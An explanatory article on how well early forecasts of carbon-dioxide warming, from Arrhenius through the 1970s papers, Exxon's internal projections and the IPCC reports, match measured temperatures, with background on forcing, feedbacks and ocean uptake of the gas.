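# How well early predictions of warming from carbon dioxide matched later observations

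## How carbon dioxide warms the Earth, and what a warming prediction contains

Carbon dioxide warms the Earth as it builds up in the air, and people add to it whenever they burn coal, oil or gas. Scientists have been estimating the size of this warming since 1896, when the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated the effect of doubling the gas. Later scientists predicted how much the Earth would warm by particular dates, and many of those dates have passed, so we can compare their predictions with measured temperatures. These comparisons usually use the global mean surface temperature, which is the average temperature near the surface over the whole Earth, normally given as a change from a reference period.

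A forecast such as "half a degree by the year 2000" is hard to compare with observations because it combines several separate estimates. Most concern physics, such as how much radiation a gas absorbs, but one is how much fuel people will burn, which physicists can't calculate. A forecaster can get either the physics or the fuel use wrong, and the final figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The greenhouse effect

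The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating to space. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) estimates these flows. It is a chapter in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. On average, 340 watts of sunlight arrive for every square metre of the planet. Clouds, air and ground reflect about 100 of those watts back to space, the air absorbs 80, and the surface absorbs the remaining 160.

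The warm surface also radiates energy, as infrared. It gives off 398 watts per square metre, but only 239 leave the top of the atmosphere. Water vapour, carbon dioxide, clouds and some rarer gases absorb most of the surface's infrared and radiate in all directions. They send 342 watts per square metre back down, more than twice what the surface absorbs directly from the sun. This is the greenhouse effect. Without it, the average surface temperature would be about −21 °C, compared with roughly 14 °C today, according to Anderson, Hawkins and Jones in *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*.

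For decades most scientists wrongly thought that more carbon dioxide wouldn't matter, because the air already stops most of the infrared. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), part of a history of climate science from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), describes an experiment that seemed to support this view. Around 1900, the Swedish scientist Knut Ångström had an assistant shine infrared through a tube of the gas. The assistant removed a third of the gas and reported almost no change in how much infrared got through, so the absorption looked "saturated". The change should have been about 1 per cent, and he reported at most 0.4 per cent, but the larger mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab.

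The Earth's temperature depends on the thin upper layers of the atmosphere, from which infrared radiation escapes to space. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which this radiation escapes. The air there is colder, so it radiates less. The Earth then loses less energy than it receives, and the whole column of air warms until the two are equal again.

There is a grain of truth in the saturation argument, though. At the wavelengths where carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly the air is already opaque, so extra gas acts mostly at the edges of the band, where absorption falls away steeply. As a result the effect depends on the ratio of new to old concentration. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount, about 3.7 watts per square metre:

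added energy = 3.7 × log₂(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

Raising carbon dioxide from 280 to 560 parts per million (ppm) adds 3.7 watts per square metre, and so does raising it from 560 to 1,120 ppm. A 50% rise, from 280 to 420 ppm, adds about 2.2. The IPCC's older value for a doubling was 3.71. Forster and colleagues raised it to 3.93, give or take 0.47, mainly because they count the quick changes in clouds, water vapour and air temperature that carbon dioxide causes before the surface warms. A value of 3.7 is accurate enough for rough calculations.

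### Forcing, feedback and the two sensitivities

Those 3.7 watts are an example of radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by an outside factor such as added carbon dioxide. Forcing starts the warming, but the amount of warming also depends on feedbacks, which are effects of the warming that in turn increase or reduce it.

Water vapour is the feedback that amplifies warming the most. It is a greenhouse gas, and warmer air holds more of it, so a little warming from carbon dioxide brings more warming from water vapour. Arrhenius recognised that carbon dioxide still controls this process, because the amount of water vapour in the air varies from day to day with the weather, while carbon dioxide stays and so sets the level around which the water vapour settles. Forster and colleagues conclude that changes in clouds very probably amplify warming too, but clouds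 remain the largest source of uncertainty in the total feedback.

The IPCC chapter ties forcing and feedback together in one line:

N = F + αT

F is the forcing, T is the warming so far, and N is the rate at which the planet is still gaining energy. The feedback parameter α is the change in the energy balance for each degree of warming, and it is negative because a warmer planet radiates more to space. Forster and colleagues estimate α at −1.16 from the physics of the separate feedbacks, which means each degree of warming sends an extra 1.16 watts per square metre to space. Amplifying feedbacks bring α closer to zero, so the planet has to warm more to offset the same forcing.

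Warming stops when N reaches zero, which happens at T = −F/α. When F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, this T is the equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling once the climate has fully adjusted. With the numbers above, it is 3.93 ÷ 1.16, or about 3.4 °C. The chapter's best estimate is slightly lower, at 3 °C, because it also draws on the warming since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates. Its likely range is 2.5 to 4 °C.

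Full adjustment takes centuries because of ocean heat uptake, the flow of heat into the sea, which accounts for 91 per cent of the energy the Earth has gained since 1971. Heat that goes into deep water doesn't warm the surface, so the surface lags behind its eventual temperature. The transient climate response is therefore a better guide for predictions of warming by a given date. It is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1 per cent a year for 70 years. The best estimate is 1.8 °C, or 60 per cent of the equilibrium figure. Confusing the two figures is an easy way to misjudge an old forecast, because a scientist who calculated 3 °C of eventual warming for a doubling had not predicted 3 °C by the time carbon dioxide doubled.

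### The links in a dated prediction

To predict how warm the Earth will be in a given year, a forecaster has to estimate emissions, concentration, forcing, eventual warming and the delay in reaching it, in that order. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) follow much the same order in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* when they work out each year how much of the warming people have caused.

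A warming prediction starts with emissions, which depend on economics and politics. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2026, 38.2 billion of it from fossil fuels, and attributes part of the fall in oil emissions to the conflict in Iran. Nobody could have foreseen that in 1970. Forecasters therefore usually assume a future path of emissions, concentrations or forcing, called a scenario. A prediction that is conditional on its scenario is called a projection.

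The forecaster must next estimate how much of the emitted gas stays in the air. About half does, according to *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026), a press release from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. Land plants and the ocean take up the other half. Adding about 7.8 billion tonnes to the air raises the concentration by 1 ppm. People emitted about 43 billion tonnes in 2025, and half of that would raise it by about 2.8 ppm. *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026), a report on the same WMO bulletin by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives the same figure for the rise from 2024 to 2025. The match isn't always this close. The rise a year earlier was larger, partly because a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had weakened the uptake on land.

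The remaining steps use the physics described above. The doubling rule converts concentration into forcing, feedbacks determine how much warming that forcing eventually causes, and ocean heat uptake determines how much of that warming has occurred by a given date.

An invented example shows how an error at each link affects a forecast. Suppose that over fifty years people emit 1,560 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and half of it stays in the air, raising the concentration from 300 to 400 ppm. Suppose also that a doubling adds 3.7 watts per square metre, that each of those watts eventually warms the Earth by 0.81 °C (or 3 °C for a doubling), and that 60 per cent of the eventual warming has arrived by the end of the fifty years. The Earth then warms by 0.75 °C over that period. Now suppose that a forecaster gets one link wrong at a time.

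| What the forecaster gets wrong | Forecaster's value | True value | Predicted warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 0.75 °C |
| Emissions, billion tonnes | 2,340 | 1,560 | 1.05 °C |
| Share that stays in the air | three quarters | half | 1.05 °C |
| Forcing per doubling, watts per square metre | 5.55 | 3.7 | 1.12 °C |
| Eventual warming per watt | 1.22 °C | 0.81 °C | 1.12 °C |
| Share of the warming that has arrived | all | 60 per cent | 1.25 °C |
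| Emissions and eventual warming per watt | 2,340 and 0.57 °C | 1,560 and 0.81 °C | 0.74 °C |

Each single error makes the predicted warming wrong by a similar amount. Two rows end at 1.05 °C, although one forecaster misjudged the economy and the other misjudged the carbon cycle, so you can't tell from the temperature alone which mistake was made. The last row is the worrying one because the forecaster expected far too much fuel burning and far too little warming from it, and the mistakes cancelled to leave an error of a hundredth of a degree. The prediction looks excellent if you compare only the final temperatures, but it would be badly wrong if emissions did turn out that high.

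So a fair check has to compare each step of the prediction with what happened, or use a measure that removes the effect of the scenario. One such measure is the implied transient response, which divides warming by the change in forcing.

### Where things stand

Before industrialisation, the air held about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide (278 ppm in 1750, according to the IPCC). The 2025 average was 426.8 ppm according to the WMO, and 425.6 ppm according to the 2026 update by Forster and colleagues, which uses measurements from the US agency NOAA. The difference changes the forcing by less than 0.02 watts per square metre, so either figure can be used to check a prediction. Both are 53 per cent above the 1750 level. Because forcing rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, this increase produces about 61 per cent of the forcing from a doubling.

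The 2026 update puts the forcing from carbon dioxide since 1750 at 2.37 watts per square metre. The doubling rule gives 2.28 with the older constant and 2.41 with the newer one, so it works well enough. Methane, nitrous oxide and some industrial gases together add 1.21. Aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, reduce the forcing by about 0.96, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.58. With other, smaller contributions, the total from human activity is 3.10. A prediction based only on carbon dioxide would leave out almost a quarter of that total.

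Observed warming averaged 1.26 °C over 2016 to 2025, relative to 1850–1900, with a range of 1.13 to 1.36. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C per decade. The observed average is lower because it describes the middle of its decade, and four or five more years of warming at the current rate make up the difference. The uncertainty is wider for the human-caused figures, 1.1 to 1.7 °C for the level and 0.2 to 0.4 °C per decade for the rate, because Forster and colleagues have to separate the human part from the effects of volcanoes, the sun and internal variability, which is the climate's natural fluctuation. Internal variability can matter a good deal in a single year. They estimate that 2024 was 0.15 °C above the human-caused level and 2022 was 0.06 °C below it.

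These numbers also allow a rough test of the energy equation. A sensitivity of 3 °C corresponds to an α of about −1.31. With a forcing of 3.10 watts per square metre and warming of 1.37 °C, about 1.3 watts per square metre (3.10 − 1.31 × 1.37) should still be accumulating, nearly all of it in the sea. Estimates based mainly on ocean temperatures give 1.12 for 2013 to 2025, with a range of 0.78 to 1.46. Closer agreement shouldn't be expected, because the forcing figure counts from 1750 and the warming figure from 1850–1900.

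Greenhouse gases other than ozone would alone have warmed the Earth by a central estimate of 1.63 °C by 2025. Aerosols and the other human influences together offset about a quarter of a degree of this warming. Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030, based on its present level and rate.

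## Deciding which predictions to count

Since 1896 scientists have made many claims about how much carbon dioxide will warm the Earth, and some are much easier to check than others. Scoring them requires first sorting them by kind and choosing a rule for which ones to include, because without a rule it's too easy to pick the ones that came true.

### Three kinds of prediction

People use the word "prediction" for three different things. A calculated response is the warming that would follow a given rise in carbon dioxide, with no date attached. A projection is a path of warming over time that holds only if its scenario comes true. A dated forecast is a claim about what will happen by a certain time.

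In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the climate modeller Jule Charney concluded that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. This calculated response isn't tied to a date, so no single year's temperature can prove it wrong. The way to check it is to compare it with other estimates of the same quantity, such as the IPCC's current likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

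Hansen, Johnson and colleagues (1981) projected warming for more than one scenario in *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, as Hansen did again in a much more famous 1988 paper.

In *Climatic Change* (1975), Wallace Broecker forecast that the cooling since 1940 would give way to pronounced warming "within a decade or so". He thought that a natural cycle was hiding the warming from carbon dioxide. He expected the average temperature to pass the limits of the previous 1,000 years by early in the twenty-first century. He made the forecast on the condition that man-made dust had little effect on the climate. The timing also depended on his natural cycle, so he could have been right about carbon dioxide and still been wrong about the date.

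Predictions of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth should be checked separately from predictions of how long the doubling would take. Arrhenius calculated that a doubling would cause 5 to 6 °C of warming, and he also guessed that people would need to burn fuel for 3,000 years to reach it.

### The rule used in 2020

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic check of old projections in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They searched for modelling papers from before the early 1990s that gave both the global temperature at two or more points in time and the future carbon dioxide concentrations that went with it. Calculating a rate of warming requires at least two temperatures, and the concentrations help show whether a projection was wrong because of the carbon dioxide levels it assumed or because of the model's physics.

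Eleven papers passed, and because two of them included several scenarios, they gave 14 projections. From the mid-1990s most climate modelling went through the IPCC, so Hausfather and colleagues added the projections in its reports of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007. They dropped the 2007 report from their main results because their forcing data ended in 2017 and ten years is too short a period to show much, which left 17 projections.

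Each projection was compared with observations only from its publication date onward. A model run over earlier years is a hindcast, and its authors already knew the observations. Modellers often tune a model, adjusting its uncertain parts until the results match known observations, so a good hindcast is weaker evidence than a good projection.

The table lists the main predictions from 1896 to 1995. Those from the early 1970s are hard to classify as either forecasts or projections, because the papers generally assumed a single path for carbon dioxide and calculated the warming by 2000. The table labels these predictions "dated forecasts".

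| Year | Author | Main kind of claim | Counted in 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius | Calculated response | No |
| 1938 | Callendar | Calculated response, and a claim that warming had begun | No |
| 1956 | Plass | Calculated response | No |
| 1965 | Revelle and colleagues | Dated forecast, to 2000 | No |
| 1967 | Manabe and Wetherald | Calculated response | No |
| 1970 | Manabe | Dated forecast, to 2000 | Yes |
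| 1970 | Mitchell | Dated forecast, to 2000 | Yes |
| 1970 | Benton | Dated forecast, to 2000 | Yes |
| 1971 | Rasool and Schneider | Calculated response, with a forecast to 2000 | Yes |
| 1972 | Sawyer | Dated forecast, to 2000 | Yes |
| 1975 | Broecker | Dated forecast, to 2010 | Yes |
| 1977 | Nordhaus | Projection | Yes |
| 1979 | Charney and colleagues | Calculated response | No |
| 1981 | Hansen and colleagues | Projection | Yes, two scenarios |
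| 1981 | Schneider and Thompson | Projection | Yes |
| 1988 | Hansen and colleagues | Projection | Yes, three scenarios |
| 1990 | IPCC, first report | Projection | Yes |
| 1993 | Manabe and Stouffer | Projection | Yes |
| 1995 | IPCC, second report | Projection | Yes |

(Anyone looking up Benton (1970), in *Carbon Dioxide and its Role in Climate Change*, should know that Hausfather and colleagues misspell the name as "Benson".)

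No prediction from before 1970 qualified. That excludes Arrhenius. It also excludes Guy Callendar, who argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide was already building up and warming the Earth. Most scientists found this implausible at the time, according to the American Institute of Physics. Gilbert Plass is excluded too, though his 1956 article reappeared with modern commentary in American Scientist's *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (2010). So are Roger Revelle and other advisers to President Lyndon Johnson, who wrote in 1965 that emissions by 2000 could cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate.

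The most serious omission is probably Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald's 1967 calculation, which gave about 2 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most of the early projections were simple calculations that combined a path of future carbon dioxide with a sensitivity taken from a more detailed model, such as theirs. The 1970s projections therefore aren't independent of one another, because to some extent they reuse a few calculated responses with different guesses about future carbon dioxide. If one of them succeeded, that is partly a success for the others.

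The eleven also don't include a 1989 model run by Ronald Stouffer, Manabe and a colleague, although Stouffer and Manabe compared it with observations in 2017. The rule covers only the global average, so it excludes claims about particular regions, rainfall or sea level.

### Remembering only the hits

Suppose twenty people who know nothing about the climate each predict the temperature change over the next thirty years by drawing a number between −1 and +1 °C from a hat. If the Earth then warms by 0.5 °C, about four of them will be within 0.2 °C of the right answer. If historians remember only those four, it will look as though people in that period could forecast the climate rather well.

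To avoid this, predictions should be chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they came true. The 2020 rule meets that standard, and it let in some poor predictions along with the good ones. But a rule can still favour one side by accident. Hausfather and colleagues required a path for carbon dioxide, so a forecast of cooling from dust alone would not have qualified, however clear it was. This would matter a great deal if such forecasts had been common. According to a popular story, climate scientists in the 1970s agreed that an ice age was coming and began predicting warming only when temperatures started to rise. If that were true, the eleven papers would leave out many failed forecasts and make early predictions look more accurate than they were.

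The story has some basis in fact. In 1963 the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell used records from nearly 200 weather stations to show that the Earth had warmed from the 1880s until about 1940 and had cooled since. As late as 1981, Hansen and colleagues wrote that the major difficulty in accepting the greenhouse theory was the lack of warming to match the rise in carbon dioxide. Scientists had also begun to suspect that smoke and dust were causing the cooling. Weart's *Aerosols* (2018) traces the revival of this idea to the 1960s, when urban smog became a major research topic. The climatologist Reid Bryson argued that dust from human activity was enough to explain the cooling, and at a meeting in 1968 he showed a graph in which dust in the Caucasus rose along with the output of the Russian economy. Mitchell calculated that there was too little dust to explain the cooling, though he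 thought its effect might eventually exceed that of carbon dioxide.

Newspapers and magazines reported on this after some harsh winters in the early 1970s. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) point out in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* that the coverage was less one-sided than people now remember. In 1975, one *New York Times* reporter wrote an article with a headline about major cooling ahead and another about a warming trend. None of the four scientists named in *Newsweek*'s much-quoted story that year offered a projection.

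### Rasool and Schneider's ice age

*Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols* (Rasool and Schneider, 1971) is the best-known scientific paper in this history. S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, of a NASA institute in New York, compared the warming from carbon dioxide with the cooling from aerosols. They used a model of a single average column of air, divided into 60 layers of half a kilometre each. For a given amount of carbon dioxide or aerosols, they calculated how much sunlight the Earth absorbed and how much infrared escaped to space, then found the surface temperature at which the two were equal.

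Rasool and Schneider placed the aerosols in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, where the particles scatter sunlight back to space but have little effect on outgoing infrared, partly because the air there is almost as warm as the ground. Adding particles therefore cools the Earth, and in the model the temperature fell faster as the layer thickened. They cited evidence that the world's dust had perhaps doubled in 60 years, and an estimate that humanity's potential to pollute would grow six- to eightfold in the next 50. They calculated that if this raised the amount of aerosol fourfold, the Earth would cool by up to 3.5 °C, and they believed that several years of such cooling could start an ice age.

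So the ice age depended on aerosols quadrupling, which Rasool and Schneider did not forecast. They wrote that nobody could rule it out within the next century, and added that nuclear power might largely have replaced fossil fuels by then. Robert Charlson and colleagues soon also objected that the calculation placed the particles below the clouds, where they could affect only the cloudless part of the Earth. In *Response* (1972), Rasool and Schneider agreed that their conclusions were "critically dependent upon the assumptions in the model".

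Rasool and Schneider also got carbon dioxide wrong, and this is the part of their work that Hausfather and colleagues count. Rasool and Schneider found that doubling the gas would warm the Earth by only 0.8 °C. They then wrote that if it increased by another 10 per cent in 30 years, the warming might be as small as 0.1 °C. The arithmetic is right, since a 10 per cent rise is about 0.14 of a doubling, but the sensitivity of 0.8 °C was far too low.

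They knew their figure was well below Manabe and Wetherald's. In a note, they attributed the gap to weaker absorption by carbon dioxide in the data they used, a different treatment of temperature in the upper air, and a different method for the wavelengths that both water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. They didn't pursue the difference because their main interest was in how the warming levels off at very high concentrations.

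In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the 2020 paper, attributes Rasool and Schneider's low estimate of warming to two omissions. First, they held the stratosphere, the layer that starts roughly 10 to 15 km up, at a constant −55 °C. Extra carbon dioxide cools this layer, so it radiates less to space, and the air below has to warm more to make up the difference. Their model therefore missed part of the forcing. Second, the Earth in their model absorbed the same amount of sunlight however much carbon dioxide they added. In reality, warmer air holds more water vapour, which absorbs some sunlight as well as infrared.

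Schneider corrected the mistake himself. In *On the Carbon Dioxide–Climate Confusion*, published in 1975, he reviewed why the models of the time disagreed and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5 and 3 °C of warming. In the same year, he and Clifford Mass used data on volcanic eruptions to refine the estimate of aerosol cooling. They found that aerosols could still cool the Earth, but that the 1971 paper had exaggerated this cooling and understated the warming from carbon dioxide. Schneider and Starley Thompson redid the projection in 1981, and Schmidt describes the new version as far more accurate. Hausfather and colleagues rightly count both the 1971 and 1981 papers, since counting only the later one would have left the earlier failure out of the record.

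### Counting the papers

To test the cooling story, Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979 about climate change over the coming decades or century, and followed up references in the papers they found. They counted a paper as "warming" if its authors projected warming or calculated it from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and as "cooling" if its authors calculated a fall in temperature from human aerosols. They counted it as neutral if its authors discussed both influences without choosing between them, or thought too little was known.

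They found 7 cooling papers, 20 neutral ones and 44 warming ones. Other scientists had cited the cooling papers 325 times by the end of 1983, the neutral ones 424 times and the warming ones 2,043 times. Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 paper alone had 306 citations, almost as many as the seven cooling papers together. Rasool and Schneider's paper accounted for 144 of the cooling papers' 325 citations.

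The balance shifted toward warming over the period. For 1971 the survey lists two cooling papers and no warming papers, so a reader of that year's journals could reasonably have thought that cooling was gaining support. The totals were 5 cooling and 13 warming papers up to 1974, and 2 cooling and 31 warming papers from 1975 to 1979.

Peterson and colleagues judged each paper themselves, and their search isn't fully repeatable because they added papers from reference lists. Most of the 71 papers also contain no dated forecast, so the survey shows which way scientists thought human influence was pushing the climate, not what temperature they expected in 2000. Still, many papers would have to be misclassified to reverse the result of 44 predicting warming and 7 predicting cooling. Separately, 24 eminent climatologists surveyed in 1977, after a severe American winter, leaned as a group towards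 slight warming.

People who tell the cooling story sometimes quote sources selectively. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 National Science Board report as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end and the next glacial age would follow. He left out both the words that put this glacial age "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, in which the board wrote that human interference had quite possibly changed the pattern already. People kept repeating the story after the survey, and Kirtley (2018) responds to them in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*.

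Hausfather and colleagues seem to have included more than the famous papers in their 2020 sample. By 1983, Benton's two-page paper had no citations and the one by the British meteorologist John Sawyer had eight, but both met the 2020 rule. A list drawn from scientists' memories would probably have missed them.

### The projections made inside Exxon

Another way to avoid selecting only the successful predictions is to take every projection from one organisation. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, did this for the oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999. They examined 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists from 1982 to 2014. Like Hausfather and colleagues, they looked for a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide or other forcing behind it.

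Twelve documents had both. Seven were internal memos and five were published papers, and together they contained 16 projections. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models for 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and copied the other four from outside research. One projection, from a 1982 briefing marked proprietary, shows the warming expected under a "High Growth" scenario for carbon dioxide.

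The 16 projections showed average warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade. Supran and colleagues found that ten were consistent with the temperatures measured up to 2019, two showed too much warming and four showed too little. After allowing for errors in the scenarios, 12 were consistent. The earliest projection, in a 1977 company presentation, came from outside research and was clearly too warm. Overall, the projections were about as accurate as those from academic and government models.

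Supran and colleagues report that 63 to 83 per cent of Exxon's projections were accurate, depending on how the projections are counted. Ten of the 16 were accurate, or 63 per cent. But some of the 16 are high, middle and low scenarios from the same source, and counting each set of scenarios once gives ten out of 12, or 83 per cent. The 2020 sample has the same problem, since three of its 17 entries are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 paper. Neither way of counting is obviously right, so it's best to report both. Exxon's 16 projections also amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests, since seven of them come from a single model in 1985.

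Exxon's public reply did not challenge these numbers. Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming* (2023) quotes a spokesman, Todd Spitler, who said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists and that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are wrong in their conclusions. His first point is fair. Exxon's scientists worked with academics and used the same physics, so their accurate predictions add little independent confirmation.

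Critics can also point to interests that Supran and colleagues declare. Supran and Oreskes had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and had supported campaigns for institutions to sell their fossil fuel shares. Oreskes had also been a paid consultant to a law firm that represents several of the plaintiffs. The firm says she worked 3.5 hours in 2017, and the authors say this work had no part in the study. The calculations use public documents and an established method, so other researchers can repeat them. Any bias is more likely to come from which documents were available.

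The project began after Rahmstorf laid measured temperatures over one Exxon graph, saw how closely they matched, and tweeted about it. Supran and colleagues then corrected for starting with a successful prediction by including every projection they could find, among them the poor one from 1977. But they could use only the internal documents that the company, a news organisation and a research centre had made public. Journalists looking for proof that Exxon knew about warming had more reason to publish a memo that predicted it than one that didn't. This is less of a worry for the published papers, since nearly all came from ExxonMobil's own lists.

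One of the published papers, by Martin Hoffert and Brian Flannery in 1985, also seems to meet the 2020 rule but isn't among the eleven. Its middle projection matched later temperatures better than any of Exxon's other 15 projections, so missing this paper in the search made the record look slightly worse than it was.

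## Checking the forecast of carbon dioxide itself

For about sixty years after 1896, scientists greatly underestimated how fast carbon dioxide would build up, and from 1970 most of them overestimated it. The early forecasts were too low because scientists assumed that people would keep burning fuel at the same rate and believed that the ocean would absorb nearly all the gas.

### A doubling in 3,000 years

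According to Anderson and colleagues, Arrhenius made his guess of 3,000 years in an 1896 lecture in Stockholm, basing it on the rate at which people were then burning fuel. He welcomed the prospect of a doubling because he thought it would give later generations a milder climate. In his famous paper of the same year, he was mainly trying to explain the ice ages and did not say outright that burning fuel would warm the Earth.

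In 1901 the Swedish meteorologist Nils Ekholm took much the same view. He expected a very obvious rise in temperature if "the present burning of pit-coal continues for some thousand years".

According to the AIP history, the geologist Arvid Högbom, a colleague of Arrhenius, had calculated that the coal burned in 1896 would raise the carbon dioxide in the air by barely a thousandth, and that seawater would absorb five-sixths of any extra gas. These figures imply that carbon dioxide would double in about 6,000 years at a constant rate of burning, or in 1,000 years if the sea absorbed none. Arrhenius's estimate of 3,000 years lies between the two, so it was probably rough.

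In *Worlds in the Making* (1908), Arrhenius put the world's coal use at about 900 million tons in 1904 and calculated that burning it added one seven-hundredth to the carbon dioxide in the air. He still thought the sea would take up five-sixths of this. He concluded that industry might change the amount in the air "to a noticeable degree in the course of a few centuries". This shortened the time to a noticeable change, but he gave no new date for a doubling, so people who sometimes say he cut the time to a few centuries are only partly right.

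If the concentration keeps rising at its present rate, it will reach 600 ppm, double the 300 ppm that Arrhenius used, in about 2087. That is about 190 years after the lecture, so his estimate of 3,000 years would be about 16 times too long.

### What steady growth does to the forecast

Arrhenius had good evidence that coal burning would not stay constant. In a footnote to the 1908 book he listed the world's coal use as 510 million tons in 1890, 550 in 1894, 690 in 1899 and 890 in 1904, which is growth of about 4 per cent a year. He wrote that carbon dioxide would build up faster if this growth went on, but he didn't calculate how much faster.

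The calculation is short. Let *a* be the first year's addition that stays in the air, as a fraction of the carbon dioxide already there, and let *g* be the yearly growth in burning. After *n* years the total addition is *a* × ((1 + *g*)ⁿ − 1) ÷ *g*. Setting this equal to 1, for a doubling, gives

*n* = ln(1 + *g* ÷ *a*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

With Arrhenius's figures, *a* is one-sixth of 1/700, or 1/4,200. The table shows how long carbon dioxide would take to double from 1904, first with one-sixth of the emitted gas staying in the air, as he assumed, and then with half, as happens today.

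| Yearly growth in burning | Years to a doubling if one-sixth stays in the air | Years to a doubling if half stays in the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,200 | 1,400 |
| 1 per cent | 378 | 272 |
| 2 per cent | 224 | 170 |
| 3 per cent | 164 | 127 |
| 4 per cent | 131 | 103 |

If burning grows by even 1 per cent a year, the forecast time falls from thousands of years to a few centuries. Growth also makes the forecast depend less on how much carbon dioxide the ocean absorbs. Tripling the share that stays in the air cuts the time to a third if burning is constant, but only from 164 years to 127 if burning grows by 3 per cent a year.

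Fossil fuel emissions have grown by a little over 2 per cent a year since the 1900s. In the 2 per cent row, with half the gas staying in the air, carbon dioxide doubles in 2074, close to the 2087 estimated above. Arrhenius could have come within a few decades of the right date if he had known how much of the gas stays in the air and guessed the growth rate correctly.

For decades, scientists continued to assume that fuel would be burned at a constant or nearly constant rate. AIP mentions a well-known 1924 estimate that burning fuel would take 500 years to double carbon dioxide even if the ocean absorbed none. This estimate seems to rest on much the same assumption, since the fuel burned in the 1920s added about 0.175 per cent a year, and at that constant rate doubling would take about 570 years. In 1938 Callendar also expected slow growth, and in 1956 Plass calculated future warming from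 emissions at the time. As late as 1970, the climatologist Helmut Landsberg wrote that carbon dioxide, rising at its current rate, might warm the Earth by 2 °C over 400 years.

### Why the ocean did not take most of the gas

The belief that the ocean would absorb the gas was reasonable, because seawater holds more than fifty times as much carbon as the air and so seemed certain to control the concentration in the air. Many scientists also expected plants to grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide and absorb the rest. Callendar objected that the thin surface layer of the ocean would soon become saturated, and that the deep water would take thousands of years to come into contact with the air. He couldn't prove this because nobody knew how fast the ocean mixed.

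Carbon-14 measurements at first seemed to support his opponents. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the upper air. Coal and oil are so old that their carbon-14 has decayed, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air and in the wood of growing trees. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess reported that fossil carbon made up barely 1 per cent of the carbon in recent wood. By then people had burned enough fuel to add about 10 per cent to the carbon dioxide in the air, so he concluded that the ocean had absorbed most of it.

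Low dilution of the air's carbon-14 by fossil carbon doesn't show that the extra carbon dioxide has left the air, because dilution depends on exchange with the sea as well as uptake by it. Carbon dioxide molecules constantly pass between air and sea in both directions. When a fossil molecule enters the water and an ordinary one comes out, the air contains less fossil carbon but just as much carbon dioxide.

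In 1957 Suess and the oceanographer Roger Revelle used carbon-14 to estimate how fast carbon dioxide moves from the air into the ocean. A typical molecule, they found, enters the surface water within about ten years. Measurements of fallout from bomb tests suggested that the whole ocean turns over in several hundred years. These rates seemed fast enough for the ocean to remove most of the gas, but Revelle knew that seawater contains a mixture of chemicals that resists changes in acidity. Dissolving more carbon dioxide makes the water more acidic, which drives some of the gas back into the air. The surface layer can therefore hold only about a tenth as much extra gas as a simple calculation would suggest.

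Revelle didn't fully see what followed from this. He assumed constant emissions and calculated that the carbon dioxide concentration would rise by no more than 40 per cent before levelling off after a few centuries. The increase passed 40 per cent in the early 2010s. But he added that warming might become significant within decades if fuel use kept growing exponentially.

Few readers understood the chemistry until two Swedish meteorologists, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly in 1959. Revelle and other advisers to President Johnson used their result in *Carbon Dioxide from Fossil Fuels*, a chapter of the 1965 report. If the carbon dioxide in seawater rises by 1 per cent, the pressure it exerts on the air rises by 12.5 per cent. So when the gas in the air increases by 12.5 per cent, the water needs only 1 per cent more to return to balance with it.

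The layer of sea that mixes with the air over a few decades is at most a few hundred metres deep. In one of the panel's cases, this layer holds 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as the air. If it took up extra gas in the same proportion, it would absorb 350 tonnes for every 100 tonnes that stay in the air. Seawater chemistry reduces this by a factor of 12.5, to 28 tonnes.

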